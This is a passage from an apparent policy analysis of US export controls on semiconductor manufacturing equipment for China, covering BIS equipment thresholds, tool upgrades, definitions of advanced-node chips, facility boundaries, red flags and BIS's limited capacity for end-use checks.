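The licence requirement under 3B993 and 3B994 applies to Footnote 5 companies. The end-use control in section 744.23 still applies to other fabs if the seller knows that they make advanced-node chips, or cannot tell whether they do. But if BIS has not named a fab and the seller has good reason to think it makes only older chips, the fab can buy a node-agnostic tool without a licence. It would then already have the tool if it later decided to make advanced chips.

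For these seven kinds of tool, BIS in effect conceded that knowing the machine was not enough. The result now depends on who the buyer is and what its factory makes, information the list was supposed to make unnecessary.

BIS also uses the list to identify suspicious orders. It publishes "red flags", warning signs that an exporter has to resolve before making a sale. Red Flag 20 concerns a supposedly older-node fab that orders equipment designed for advanced chips, such as a tool in the countrywide part of 3B001. According to BIS, the mismatch indicates that the fab makes advanced chips or intends to. An order for a node-agnostic tool doesn't indicate this, because a fab that makes only 28 nm chips would order the same tool.

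### Two ways to get a threshold wrong

Restricting tools at a lower level of performance covers more of the machines that can make advanced chips, but it usually also covers more machines for ordinary production. Raising the threshold usually has the opposite effect.

Chinese companies probably bought about 90 immersion scanners in 2024. If, for illustration, all of them were in the middle band and a fifth were used to make 7 nm chips, a countrywide ban on everything up to 2.40 nm would have stopped those 18 machines, along with 72 used for other work. A ban that ended at 1.50 nm would have let all 90 through. A limit somewhere in between would help only if the advanced production lines had the more accurate machines.

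The first error costs toolmakers most of a large legitimate business and leaves fabs without a machine they need for 28 nm chips. The second can defeat the purpose of the control even if very few buyers misuse their machines, because three or four scanners might be enough to meet Huawei's 2026 target.

After the October 2022 rule, BIS received complaints that some entries were too narrow and others too broad. One commenter said that the entry for depositing cobalt by electroplating did not cover "electroless" plating, an alternative method that serves the same purpose at 14 nm and below. BIS agreed and added it. Another said that the entry for filling gaps with cobalt or tungsten covered tools that fabs use for mature chips and can buy outside the United States, and asked BIS to delete tungsten. The December 2024 list still includes tungsten, but only for machines that deposit it selectively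 from the bottom up, and it drops the earlier 3 nm limit on voids.

BIS has also found faults in its own specifications. In December 2024 it deleted one deposition paragraph after concluding that the parameters did not cover the machines it meant to control, which other paragraphs already covered. It also removed a vacuum requirement from two more paragraphs, because the pressure in the chamber that moves wafers between steps can vary from system to system, and a machine that did the same job at a different pressure would have fallen outside the controls.

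In several cases BIS has replaced one threshold with two. Its former limit for radical-assisted deposition was similar to the current one in 3B993, which covers machines that can fill features at a pitch below 100 nm. That limit probably covered tools for making 28 nm chips, whose wiring has a 90 nm pitch. BIS now keeps in 3B001 only the machines that can work at a pitch below 45 nm, with openings narrower than 35 nm, and lists the less capable ones in 3B993.

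A toolmaker could take an etching machine with 20 temperature elements out of 3B001 by fitting only 19, so BIS also added a paragraph to 3B993. That paragraph covers machines with at least 10 elements and valves that switch in less than 500 milliseconds, which would include the redesigned machine. This reduces the incentive for small design changes, but mainly for sales to Footnote 5 companies. For other buyers, the difference between 19 and 20 elements still decides whether the list requires a licence.

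### Upgrades that raise output or accuracy

Toolmakers also sell parts and software that improve machines already in use. These upgrades are a problem for a list-based control because the exporter and the licensing officer assessed the machine as it was when it was sold. In December 2024, BIS responded by adding some of the upgrades to the list.

The most specific of these controls, a paragraph of 3B993, covers equipment designed or modified to raise the number of wafers that a controlled immersion scanner processes per hour by more than 1%. Companion entries cover software and technical know-how for the same purpose. Higher speed offsets some of the scanner time that multipatterning uses, though it doesn't make the pattern any finer.

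One per cent is a low limit. The NXT:1980Di's advertised rate is 275 wafers an hour, so an increase of three wafers an hour would exceed it. At a more realistic 4,000 exposures a day, and 50 immersion exposures for each 7 nm wafer, a 1% gain would give one scanner the capacity for about 290 extra wafers a year, and 90 scanners about 26,000.

The rule defines the increase as an average "over any time interval", which could make it quite broad. A part that prevents stoppages would raise the scanner's average over a month even if its top speed stayed the same, so the paragraph, read literally, might cover that part too. An ordinary spare is easier to defend because it is meant to restore the machine's normal output, but the rule doesn't define the boundary between maintenance and improvement.

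Other new controls concern accuracy. A fab can improve overlay without modifying the scanner by measuring wafers more carefully and using the measurements to correct the exposures. 3B993 therefore covers stand-alone instruments that improve an advanced scanner's overlay or focus by measuring a wafer's shape before exposure. It also covers certain instruments that check alignment after exposure with an accuracy of 0.5 nm or better. BIS cited multipatterning as the reason for these controls.

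This somewhat weakens the scanner threshold. A 1980i supported by excellent measuring equipment may align patterns on real wafers better than a 2000i in a badly run fab, but the list classifies each scanner by its own overlay figure.

Software is the other way to upgrade a tool past the line. Entry 3D993 covers chip-design software for circuits that use multipatterning and computational lithography software for DUV masks. Computational lithography uses computer models to predict how a pattern will print and to correct the mask. Before December 2024, the controls covered such software only if it was for EUV. BIS explained that the software not yet controlled could take DUV below 40 nm and help divide a complex pattern among several masks.

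The list has no equivalent of the 1% rule for parts that improve a scanner's own overlay. If a replacement part improved a machine's overlay from 1.6 to 1.5 nm, the machine would match the description in 3B001, but it would already be in China, so BIS would have to control the upgrade through another provision. BIS said that its controls on software and technology for developing 3B993 tools were meant to restrict anything that could "modify or improve" DUV scanners, so it evidently sees improvement as a kind of development.

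Like the rest of 3B993, these upgrade controls require a licence only for Footnote 5 companies, so other fabs can buy the upgrades unless another rule applies.

### Software keys and dormant functions

Vendors often protect software with a key, a code that lets the customer use the program for a certain period. These keys give regulators a second chance to intervene after delivery. Under section 734.19 of the EAR, as BIS amended it in December 2024, a key needs the same authorisation as the software or hardware it unlocks, even if it only renews an existing subscription.

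Suppose a fab bought computational lithography software in 2023, when it needed no licence, and renews its key every year. If BIS then adds the fab to the Entity List with a Footnote 5 designation, the vendor needs a licence before sending the next key, even though the fab has used the software for years. A licence for the software normally also covers its keys until the licence expires, but not upgrades.

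The rule does not apply to keys that "unlock dormant functionality", meaning keys that turn on a new feature in a product the customer can already use. BIS acknowledged that such a feature can make an uncontrolled item controlled, or subject a controlled item to stricter controls. But it already had policies for these cases, which differ between categories of goods, and it did not want the new rule to change them. A note adds only that new features may affect how an item is classified.

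One description of an alignment instrument in 3B993 requires "fast wavelength switching", meaning that the instrument can change the colour of its light and take a measurement in less than 25 milliseconds. If a manufacturer ships an instrument with this function turned off and sells the key a year later, the instrument may have belonged in 3B993 from the start because it always had the ability, or it may have entered 3B993 only when the customer typed in the key. The section on software keys doesn't settle the question. A company that took the second view would have shipped the hardware under a weaker control than its capability justified.

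BIS recognized the difficulty and asked the public to comment on how its rule for ordinary keys should relate to the treatment of keys for dormant functions. The exemption makes sense for products whose extra features are harmless, but it leaves makers of chipmaking tools to work out from older policies how such keys are treated.

### When an upgrade counts as "development"

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (December 2023) describe a case in which a Chinese chipmaker asks a toolmaker based in the United States or an allied country for parts, software or technology to upgrade a machine the toolmaker made. The machine is in a Chinese fab that makes chips, but not advanced-node ones.

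Section 744.23, which contains the end-use control on advanced fabs, also covers chipmaking tools. Paragraph (a)(4) requires a licence to send listed items to China for the "development" or "production" of such tools, and is aimed mainly at China's effort to build its own toolmaking industry. BIS decided that the upgrade was "development", so the toolmaker needed authorisation even though the machine already existed and the fab made older chips.

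This is less severe than it sounds, because the authorisation was already available. BIS had created a temporary general licence in October 2023 to give toolmakers in the United States and allied countries time to find suppliers outside China. A general licence authorises every transaction that meets its conditions, so a company doesn't have to apply each time. This one applies when the recipient in China is developing or producing parts or equipment at the direction of a company that has its headquarters in the United States or an allied country and is not majority Chinese-owned.

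The upgrade does not fit those words very naturally, because the chipmaker asked for it. BIS looked at the substance of the deal and reasoned that the toolmaker could have used the licence to build an improved machine in China and sell it to the chipmaker. Upgrading the old machine has the same result, and neither case involves a Chinese company developing its own tool. BIS added that the toolmaker still "directs" the shipment even if the customer made the request.

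The licence allows quite a lot of delegation. The toolmaker may direct a company from outside the allied countries to send the equipment. BIS also said that an allied company operating in China could have a Chinese company make 3B001 parts or equipment to upgrade or repair its tools, and that the Chinese company could transfer them under the licence if it had directions in writing.

BIS treats repair differently. It said in another answer that putting a part into a finished item, for example to repair it, is neither development nor production. That answer was about parts that are subject to the EAR but not on the control list, such as screws and tubing. The difference between repair and upgrade therefore matters, but in practice the two overlap. A manufacturer may have stopped making the original part, and its replacement may be faster or more accurate. BIS doesn't say in these answers how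 to treat a repair that also improves the machine.

BIS's reading makes sense if the aim is to keep China from building its own tools, but it does less to keep a fab from advancing. The toolmaker can use the licence because the fab currently makes older chips, yet the upgrade may be one of the things the fab needs to make advanced ones later. The example assumes that no other licence requirement applies, so a controlled part or a listed buyer would change the result. Otherwise, BIS put no limit on how much the upgrade could improve the machine.

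### A licence due to expire on 31 December

The temporary general licence in the Bureau of Industry and Security's General Order No. 4 overcomes only the requirement in section 744.23(a)(4). A company cannot use it to avoid the Entity List, the countrywide controls in 3B001 or the end-use control on advanced fabs.

*REVISION BIS LICENSE TYPE C65* (2024), a notice to exporters, records that BIS added many of its newly listed items to the licence in December 2024. These include the productivity upgrades, the alignment instruments and the multipatterning software, but not the seven kinds of tool BIS had just moved from 3B001. BIS also extended the licence for less sensitive chipmaking items by a year to avoid disrupting supply chains, so the authorisations for both groups now expire on 31 December 2026.

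No further extension of the general licence had come to light by early December 2026. The two rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in November did not provide one. The rule on remote access to chips amends ten parts of the EAR but not part 736, which contains the licence. The notice on the Affiliates Rule concerns part 736 but only prolongs that rule's suspension. BIS may still act in the last weeks of the year, but it has given companies no notice this time, whereas in 2024 it told them more than a year ahead that the licence would continue.

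If the licence lapses, the upgrade in BIS's example will still count as development, and the toolmaker will have to apply for an individual licence, as will allied companies that have parts made in China for their own tools. The lapse would tighten the rules on upgrades considerably without changing any technical threshold, but it would affect ordinary supply arrangements as well as the upgrades that might worry BIS.

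### Machines that third parties have altered

A fab can upgrade a tool without the original manufacturer's help. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese chipmakers had improved older ASML immersion scanners, with help from outside ASML, to make more advanced chips. There appear to be no published measurements of the altered machines' accuracy, so it is unclear whether any has crossed the 1.50 nm line. A fab that is short of scanner time may value extra speed as much as extra accuracy.

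Red Flag 23 applies when a customer asks a company to service, install, upgrade or maintain a machine that a third party has altered since export "for a more advanced end use" that would normally need a licence. BIS says that the alteration is a sign that the machine is in a prohibited use, and that the company has to resolve the matter before doing the work.

Red Flag 22 covers machines with a doubtful history. If a fab asks for service on a controlled scanner and the manufacturer has reason to think that nobody obtained the necessary licence, the manufacturer again has to check whether anyone did before servicing it. If it goes ahead anyway, it risks committing a separate offence, acting with knowledge of a violation. This matters for second-hand tools, which may have had several owners.

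An engineer who opens a scanner can probably recognise a part that the manufacturer did not supply, but it is harder to tell why the fab fitted it. The fab might have wanted to increase 7 nm output or 28 nm output, or the original part might have broken and the fab could not get another. Red Flag 23 depends on that purpose, so the manufacturer again has to ask what the fab is making.

The red flag also applies only when somebody covered by the rules is asked to service the tool. If a Chinese company alters a scanner using parts that are not subject to the EAR, US law may not reach the alteration at all. A fab that has found outsiders who can upgrade its scanners may also ask them, rather than the manufacturer, to do the maintenance.

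## Drawing the line by the chip a factory makes

Under section 744.23 of the EAR, the main end-use control on chipmaking, an etching machine that needs no licence under the control list may still need one if the fab that ordered it makes advanced-node chips. To apply this rule, BIS has to define which chips are advanced and where one fab ends and another begins, and the seller has to find out what its customer is producing. Chipmakers can design their chips and buildings to fall outside those definitions.

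### Section 744.23 step by step

Suppose a company receives an order from a Chinese chipmaker that is not on the Entity List. Under the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the company would go through four steps:

1. Check that the EAR cover the item. They cover anything shipped from the United States, US-made goods anywhere and some foreign-made goods.
2. Check the destination. The control applies to fabs in Macau and in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.
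3. Check the use. The item has to be for developing or producing chips. Packaging and testing don't count as production unless they change the chip's technology level.
4. Work out what the company knows, or has reason to know, about the fab at the time of shipment.

That knowledge determines which items need a licence, assuming no other rule applies:

| What the seller knows about the fab | Listed etching machine | Unlisted air filter for the cleanroom |
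|---|---|---|
| It makes advanced-node chips | Licence | Licence |
| It makes chips, but the node is unknown | Licence | No licence |
| It makes only older chips | No licence | No licence |

The licence requirement for known advanced fabs covers even unlisted technical knowledge, such as instructions for repairing a machine, as the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its December 2023 answers. The requirement also applies regardless of which chips the item will help make, so once a facility produces some advanced-node chips, a machine for its 28 nm line needs a licence too.

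This gives sellers different incentives. A filter maker that learns of a 7 nm line has to apply for a licence it would not otherwise have needed, so it may prefer not to find out. The maker of the etching machine has to apply unless it knows the fab makes only older chips, so it has good reason to ask, but also to accept a reassuring answer.

No EAR licence exception (a standing permission for shipments that meet set conditions) overrides these clauses, so a company that needs a licence under them has to apply for one. BIS presumes that it will approve the application if the fab's owner is an American or allied company without a Chinese majority owner. It usually presumes that it will refuse applications for Chinese-owned fabs, but reviews them case by case if a foreign-made item outside the control does the same job. An American toolmaker can therefore argue that the fab would otherwise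 buy a Japanese machine. Toolmakers may often be able to argue this, because US allies have relied mainly on lists of controlled items.

### Which chips count as advanced

The Bureau of Industry and Security defined advanced-node chips in section 772.1 of the EAR in October 2023 and has since revised the part on DRAM. A chip counts as advanced if it meets any one of the criteria for its type.

| Type of chip | Criteria |
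|---|---|
| Logic, which does the computing | Non-planar transistors, or a node of 16/14 nm or below |
| NAND, which keeps data when the power is off | 128 layers or more |
| DRAM, which holds the data a processor is working on | A memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres (µm²), a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

(Through-silicon vias are vertical connections that run through a chip, usually so that makers can stack several chips on top of one another.)

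A node is only a label, so a chipmaker could try to avoid the node test by choosing another name. SMIC calls its second 7 nm process N+2, a name that includes no length. The transistor test is harder to get around. Non-planar transistors, such as the fin-shaped ones in Huawei's Kirin 9030, rise above the surface of the silicon, and a laboratory can see them by cutting a chip open. A fab could keep flat transistors and shrink everything else, but flat transistors leak too much current at these sizes, which is why the leading chipmakers switched to fins.

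However, a laboratory can cut a chip open only after the fab has made it, and the seller has to decide before the tool ships. Verification is easier under BIS's controls on the chips themselves. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) tightened those controls in January 2025, it favoured the node as a criterion because the node is "immediately verifiable by the foundry". The foundry, a company that makes chips for others, is the exporter that has to obey those controls, and it knows its own process. Under section 744.23, the fab is the customer, so the toolmaker has to rely on what the fab tells it or on other evidence.

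The NAND test is precise, but a maker can improve a chip without adding layers. If the layout stays the same, a 120-layer chip that stores four bits in each cell holds 25% more data than a 128-layer chip that stores three, yet only the 128-layer chip meets the definition. A fab that avoided the limit this way would get slower, less durable memory, because each cell stores more bits.

Any fixed limit will also cover more ordinary production as the industry advances. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), the US chip industry's trade body, asked BIS whether it meant to keep its thresholds fixed. It pointed out that the National Security Advisor had rejected the old "sliding scale" policy, under which the United States tried to stay a couple of generations ahead, but that no regulation mentioned the change. If the thresholds do not move, more fabs will come under section 744.23 simply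 because customers want newer chips.

### How BIS rewrote the DRAM test

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security defined advanced DRAM as DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less. It dropped that test in December 2024, explaining that a fab could make DRAM substantially denser without reducing the half-pitch.

One way is to use a more compact cell, the tiny circuit that stores one bit. Engineers describe the cell's area as a multiple of the square of the half-pitch, F. A common design takes up 6F², which at 18 nm is

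6 × (0.018 µm)² ≈ 0.0019 µm²

A 4F² cell with a half-pitch of 20 nm would have an area of 0.0016 µm². It would be smaller than the controlled cell, but it would have passed the old test because 20 nm is above the limit.

Chipmakers can also fit more memory into the same area by stacking DRAM chips. A stack of four holds four times as much as a single chip in roughly the same footprint, whatever the chips' half-pitch. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor in most AI accelerators, consists of such stacks. BIS acknowledged that the old definition did not capture HBM.

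The December 2024 rule therefore replaced half-pitch with cell area and memory density. A DRAM chip counted as advanced if its memory cells each took up less than 0.0019 µm² or its density was greater than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. For stacked chips, density meant the capacity of the whole stack divided by its footprint. BIS said it did not intend to change which fabs the control affected, only to prevent future workarounds.

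The new figures did not achieve this. BIS had taken them from the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast, which gives an 18 nm DRAM chip a cell area of 0.00194 µm² and a density of 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The cell area is the theoretical 6F² value, and the density follows if cells cover about 60% of the chip. A chip that matched the roadmap would have met the old definition but narrowly missed both new limits, because its cell was slightly too large and its density only equalled a limit it had to exceed.

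In January 2025, BIS said that DRAM in production at the 18 nm level differed from the roadmap's theoretical model. It raised the limit on cell area to 0.0026 µm², lowered the density limit to 0.20 gigabits and added the test based on through-silicon vias. It also corrected a note that had measured density in gigabytes, each of which is eight gigabits. BIS acknowledged that the revision would cover DRAM facilities that the December definition had missed. Exporters had to comply with the December figures for only a month.

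Ideal 6F² cells show the effect most clearly. The table uses only the area test, so a chip could still meet the definition through its density or its vias.

| Half-pitch | Cell area | Advanced under the December 2024 limit? | Advanced under the January 2025 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 nm | 0.0017 µm² | Yes | Yes |
| 18 nm | 0.0019 µm² (0.00194 before rounding) | No | Yes |
| 19 nm | 0.0022 µm² | No | Yes |
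| 20 nm | 0.0024 µm² | No | Yes |
| 21 nm | 0.0026 µm² (0.00265 before rounding) | No | No |

This may have mattered because of the DRAM maker CXMT. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, written for SemiAnalysis, reported that the 2022 rule covered CXMT's most advanced process. They say that the 2023 rules calculated half-pitch differently and so no longer covered the process, although it had not changed, and that CXMT renamed it from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm. If 19 nm were the true half-pitch, the process would fall between the December and January limits.

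BIS did not name CXMT, but its explanation in January 2025 supports the broader claim that a theoretical measure had let actual production escape the controls. Patel and colleagues also hint that toolmakers' lobbying led to the 2023 change. Their only evidence is that the change suited the toolmakers and that Applied Materials had earned more than $3 billion from CXMT.

The current test is harder to avoid because it measures what makes the memory useful. A designer could stop at 3,000 vias, but the vias carry data between the layers of a stack, so using fewer would probably make the memory slower. A maker could also use larger cells, but would then get less memory from each wafer.

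### Where one fab ends and the next begins

The licence requirement applies to a "facility", which the EAR define as a building or outdoor area where people use an item for a particular purpose. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023), each building is a separate facility, even on a shared campus. For example, if a site has one building for 14 nm chips and another for 28 nm chips, a seller can supply the 28 nm building without a licence under this provision, as long as the seller has taken sufficient care to ensure that the item is only for unrestricted work. If the company ran both lines in one building, the control would cover everything in it.

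A chipmaker planning a new site can therefore keep its older production outside the control by putting it in a separate building. This need not be very inconvenient, because large fabs already move wafers between machines on automated overhead tracks, and a track can run from one building to the next.

Patel and colleagues describe such a link at SMIC, a wafer bridge between a building on the Entity List that makes advanced logic chips and another that could freely import tools because it officially ran only older processes. They consider the buildings one continuous cleanroom and "effectively one fab". They suggest that the buildings share something, but don't say which wafers cross the bridge. The bridge makes sharing easy, but it doesn't prove that SMIC used the second building's tools for 7 nm chips.

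Later accounts add little independent evidence. Tom's Hardware's *US Congressman accuses SMIC of making 7nm chips for China* repeats the October 2024 disclosure and reports that Representative McCaul wanted the government to suspend SMIC's licences unless China allowed a thorough audit. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers fire back at government's chip sanctions against China* identifies the linked buildings as SMIC's advanced Fab SN1 in Shanghai and an old plant that processes 200 mm wafers. The bridge probably connects Fab SN1 to a different building, because advanced fabs use 300 mm wafers and machines for one size generally can't process the other.

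Five weeks after Patel and colleagues published their account, BIS issued Red Flag 27, which does not mention SMIC but fits its case. The red flag applies when a customer's building is physically connected to one that makes advanced-node chips, in a way that allows production across both. The seller must then treat the two as a single facility unless it can show that the destination building does not produce advanced-node chips. BIS says the seller should resolve the red flag by requesting an advisory opinion, a written answer from BIS about how the rules apply to a particular case.

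This improves on the earlier guidance because the seller can no longer simply accept the customer's description of the second building. An enclosed bridge is also easier to check for than the contents of a wafer, because it is hard to hide from the engineers who install tools. But a company can still leave its buildings unconnected and truck wafers between them in sealed containers. That would be slower, and the production might well break the rules, but there would be no bridge to alert the seller.

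The same December rule created a licence exception for some fabs that are under end-user restrictions but "not currently producing" advanced-node chips. They can buy some older equipment if they submit notices and reports to BIS, and one company was eligible at the start. Representative Moolenaar objected that BIS treated SMIC's sites inconsistently. According to Tom's Hardware, his letter contrasted SMIC's Beijing operation, which makes 28 nm and older chips but faced a strict policy of refusal, with its Shanghai operation, which could still buy equipment for its 200 mm plant even though it also runs Fab SN1. If that account is right, the company's legal structure mattered more in this case than which of its sites made the advanced chips.

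### When research becomes production

A fab usually makes trial wafers for a year or more before it sells a new generation of chips. The clause covers items for both "development" and "production", but only at a facility that produces advanced-node chips. A site that only develops them might therefore fall outside the clause.

BIS tried to prevent this by saying that its October 2023 rule included research fabs that may not manufacture in volume. In its December 2023 answers, it confirmed that a "facility" could be a research fab, a place outside the cleanroom, or a building for early manufacturing steps or late product engineering. That might include a separate mask workshop, which the Semiconductor Industry Association had asked about earlier that year, but the answer doesn't mention masks.

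One commenter noticed a conflict with the EAR's definitions, which count all the stages before serial production, including prototypes and pilot production, as "development." The commenter asked whether "production" occurs at a research fab that makes only prototypes, does not intend to sell them and is not capable of serial production. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not decide, and invited the commenter to send more details, for example by requesting an advisory opinion.

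The commenter's reading follows the definitions more closely, but it would weaken the control badly. A fab could install and adjust all the tools for a new process during the research stage, and the licence requirement would begin only when the fab had little left to buy. BIS's broader reading avoids this, although it leaves little difference between two terms that the regulations define separately.

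Hua Hong's Fab 6 is a recent example. It is nominally an older-node plant, but research on a 7 nm process reportedly began there in 2025. That research may already have made the whole building an advanced facility under BIS's reading, while the commenter's reading would have kept it outside this clause until serial production began. The government's letters to toolmakers in April 2026 made it less urgent to choose between the two. BIS can send such a letter if it sees an unacceptable risk of a prohibited use, without establishing what the fab already produces.

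### The request for a list of fabs

The Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS in January 2023 that most sellers of ordinary goods had no way of knowing whether a covered fab would use them. A valve or chemical maker may sell to a distributor, which supplies a parts maker, which supplies a toolmaker, and only the toolmaker deals with the fab. Two exporters could also investigate the same customer and reach different conclusions, and the less cautious one would get the business.

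The association asked BIS to publish a list of the fabs that do covered work. BIS already had a list for a similar rule on military end users, but it was not exhaustive, so exporters still had to investigate companies that weren't on it. For chip fabs, the association wanted an exhaustive list if possible. This would have given sellers certainty, but any new advanced fab could have bought freely until BIS added it. The association accepted that BIS would have to update the list as fabs started or stopped covered production.

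BIS said in 2023 that it supported the idea, and in December 2024 it responded through the Entity List. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* counts 140 new entries and 14 modified ones. BIS also listed firms that build chipmaking tools, so many of these companies are not fabs. Sixteen entities received the Footnote 5 designation, which subjects them to the strictest rules on foreign-made tools.

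This settled the question for the companies that BIS named on the Entity List, but the industry association had asked BIS to name facilities rather than companies. The list is also not exhaustive, and BIS reminded exporters that they still had to investigate everyone else.

New companies are the main weakness, because they can order equipment before BIS has had time to investigate them. Patel and colleagues described this problem a few weeks before BIS published its additions. Pengjin High-Tech, a start-up that was not on the list, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced logic chips. Pensun, one of the two firms that had reportedly bought equipment suited to 7 nm chips, was not listed either and was building a fab next to one of SMIC's in Shenzhen. These locations don't prove that the firms share tools. Patel and colleagues consider the firms part of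 a network organised by Huawei, which they estimated would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024.

BIS wrote several red flags for such cases. Red Flag 24 applies when a new customer shares senior managers or leading engineers with a listed company, especially if the seller used to supply that company with the same item. Red Flag 25 covers a new customer that asks for an item designed for a company that is now listed. Red Flag 21 covers orders that hide the final user, such as a distributor with no factory ordering a machine that the supplier would normally install itself. The warnings are sensible, but a customer with new managers and a standard order would not trigger them.

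In January 2025, BIS extended the Footnote 5 rules on foreign-made tools to any facility that produces advanced-node logic or DRAM chips (but not NAND), whether or not its owner is on the list. A chipmaker can therefore no longer avoid these rules just by using a company that BIS has not named. But the rules apply to an unlisted fab only if the seller knows what it makes, which is the problem the list was meant to solve. Key allies are exempt from these extraterritorial controls, and McGuire (2025), in testimony to Congress, argued that suspending the exemptions would close some of the most significant gaps.

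The Affiliates Rule, which is still suspended, would cover firms at least half owned by listed entities. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked for more time to comply and for guidance on several questions. Even if the rule returns, it will not cover a neighbouring firm linked to a listed company only by staff, contracts or a minority shareholding.

The letters about Hua Hong avoid some of these problems, because BIS can send one as soon as it suspects a particular fab. But BIS names the fab only to the companies that receive a letter. Their competitors have to judge the same fab for themselves, and under section 744.23, not having received a letter does not excuse them if they get it wrong.

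## Checking what a delivered tool is used for, and proving a breach

Once a machine is running in a Chinese fab, only the fab can be sure which chips it is making. The toolmaker's engineers may learn something about its use when they service it, US officials may visit, and a laboratory may later cut open a chip bought in a shop. These sources show where a machine is much more reliably than what it is used for. When BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million in 2026, the case depended on who had received the machines, not on what the customer made with them.

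### What each source can show

A toolmaker can ask its customer to state in writing what it will make with a machine. If the statement is false, BIS has a reason to act against the customer, and the seller can at least show that it asked. But the seller cannot test the statement by examining the machine, as the purchases by SiEn and Pensun showed. A statement can also be true when the customer signs it and go out of date later, as could have happened at Hua Hong's Fab 6.

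BIS can send someone to check on a delivered tool. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes these visits, called end-use checks. The visitors are usually export control officers, enforcement staff whom BIS posts abroad. They check whether the company is genuine, whether it received the item, and whether it has used the item up or sent it to another country. BIS grades the result as favourable if it detected no violation, unfavourable if it found a violation or false information, and unverified if it could not tell. About a quarter of checks are graded unfavourable or unverified.

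The officers' questions are better suited to a box of chips that a middleman might forward to Russia, the Senate panel's main concern, than to an etching machine. A fab can change what it makes without moving the machine, so matching the serial number and location to the export papers doesn't show what the machine will process after the visit. The fab could run 28 nm wafers while the officer is there and 7 nm wafers afterwards, since the difference is mostly in the recipe. To detect the change, the officer would need production records or sample wafers, and the expertise to interpret them. A visit is more useful for finding cruder breaches, such as a missing machine, a factory that doesn't exist or an undeclared bridge to the building next door.

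BIS also needs the agreement of China's commerce ministry to inspect a Chinese factory, and the ministry takes part in arranging the visit, so the factory has time to prepare.

The manufacturer usually knows more than a visitor. Its field engineers may be in the fab every week, and their records can include running hours, faults, replaced parts and adjustments. But much of this information would look the same whether the fab was making 28 nm or 7 nm chips. A scanner that makes 4,000 passes a day can process more 28 nm wafers or fewer 7 nm ones, and its parts will wear out at about the same rate. Better clues would be the overlay the fab asks the engineers to achieve, the number of alignment marks it measures on each wafer, and whether it insists on sending wafers back to the same scanner. These would suggest that the fab is doing demanding multipatterning, but they wouldn't identify the product,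 because DRAM makers use multipatterning too.

Many machines can also send performance data to the manufacturer over a network. The customer normally decides whether to connect them and treats its recipes as trade secrets, so a fab hiding a breach could disconnect them. The manufacturer has a reason not to investigate, since it might lose the customer if it found a violation. The manufacturer also loses most of this information once its engineers stop visiting.

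Laboratory analysis is the only one of these sources that does not need the fab's cooperation. It identified SMIC's N+3 process in the Kirin 9030, and it showed that the supposed 5 nm chip in Huawei's 2025 laptop was made with the older N+2 process. Fin-shaped transistors in a chip are good evidence that some fab has made an advanced-node chip, because those transistors alone meet the legal definition.

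It is much weaker evidence against a particular machine or seller. The pattern on a chip can show that the fab used quadruple patterning, but not which individual scanner it used or which company supplied the etching machine. It doesn't normally show which of a company's buildings made the chip either, and section 744.23 depends on the building. If SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, as analysts have reported, two companies could soon be using the same process, and recognising it would no longer identify the manufacturer. The evidence also arrives late, because a laboratory can't buy a chip until the fab has installed its tools, developed the process and made the chips, and Huawei has put them on sale. Chips that go straight into a Chinese data centre or a weapon may never reach a laboratory.

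### How many checks BIS can make

In 2024 BIS had 11 export control officers in nine countries, including officers in mainland China and Hong Kong, according to the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Each officer also covers the surrounding area. For countries that no officer covers, BIS sends pairs of agents, called Sentinel teams, who make 25 to 30 checks in a week. In a 40-hour week, that is about an hour and a half per check, including travel. This may be enough time to find out whether a distributor has an office, but not to audit a fab.

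BIS made 1,304 checks related to Russian diversion in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, about a fifth of them through Sentinel teams. If the 11 officers made all the others, each averaged about 47 a year on Russia alone. The Senate staff published no comparable total for Chinese fabs, but they repeated a former official's statement to a House committee that BIS had only one employee proficient in Mandarin while the official worked there.

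BIS's analysts in Washington work with computer systems from 2006. Licensing officers can search for only one company at a time, and some fields require an exact match, so a search for "Inc." may miss a company that the database records as "Incorporated". These limits are a particular handicap when checking buyers in China, where a company with long-standing connections may be newly formed and have an unfamiliar name. In an earlier study by CSIS, BIS staff estimated that they spent about 80% of their time looking for relevant data and 20% analysing it.

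Accounts of BIS's funding growth differ. The Senate staff put its budget at $191 million and reported that funding for its core export control work had been essentially flat since 2010 after inflation. *Export Controls* (2025), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that BIS's funding grew by 52% after inflation between fiscal years 2013 and 2024. GAO's figure starts later and covers the whole bureau, including an office created in 2022 to protect American communications technology from foreign interference. That office has little to do with exports, but it received 104 of the 182 positions that BIS gained.

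| BIS positions | Fiscal year 2013 | Fiscal year 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Export administration, including licensing | 217 | 218 |
| Export enforcement | 171 | 247 |
| Whole bureau | 403 | 585 |

BIS's enforcement staffing has grown by 44%, while the number of people who write the rules and review licences has hardly changed. Over roughly the same period, the number of licences BIS handles rose from about 20,000 in 2012 to more than 40,000 in 2023. The 247 enforcement positions cover every kind of controlled item in every country. About 9% of all positions at the bureau were vacant at the end of fiscal year 2024, and GAO found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needed.

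BIS told the Senate staff that it needed about $75 million more each year, plus a one-time $100 million for its computers. More officers could visit more fabs more often, and better software could connect a new buyer to a listed one. But even with both, an officer inspecting an etching machine could not see what it had made the month before.

### When a change of use needs a licence

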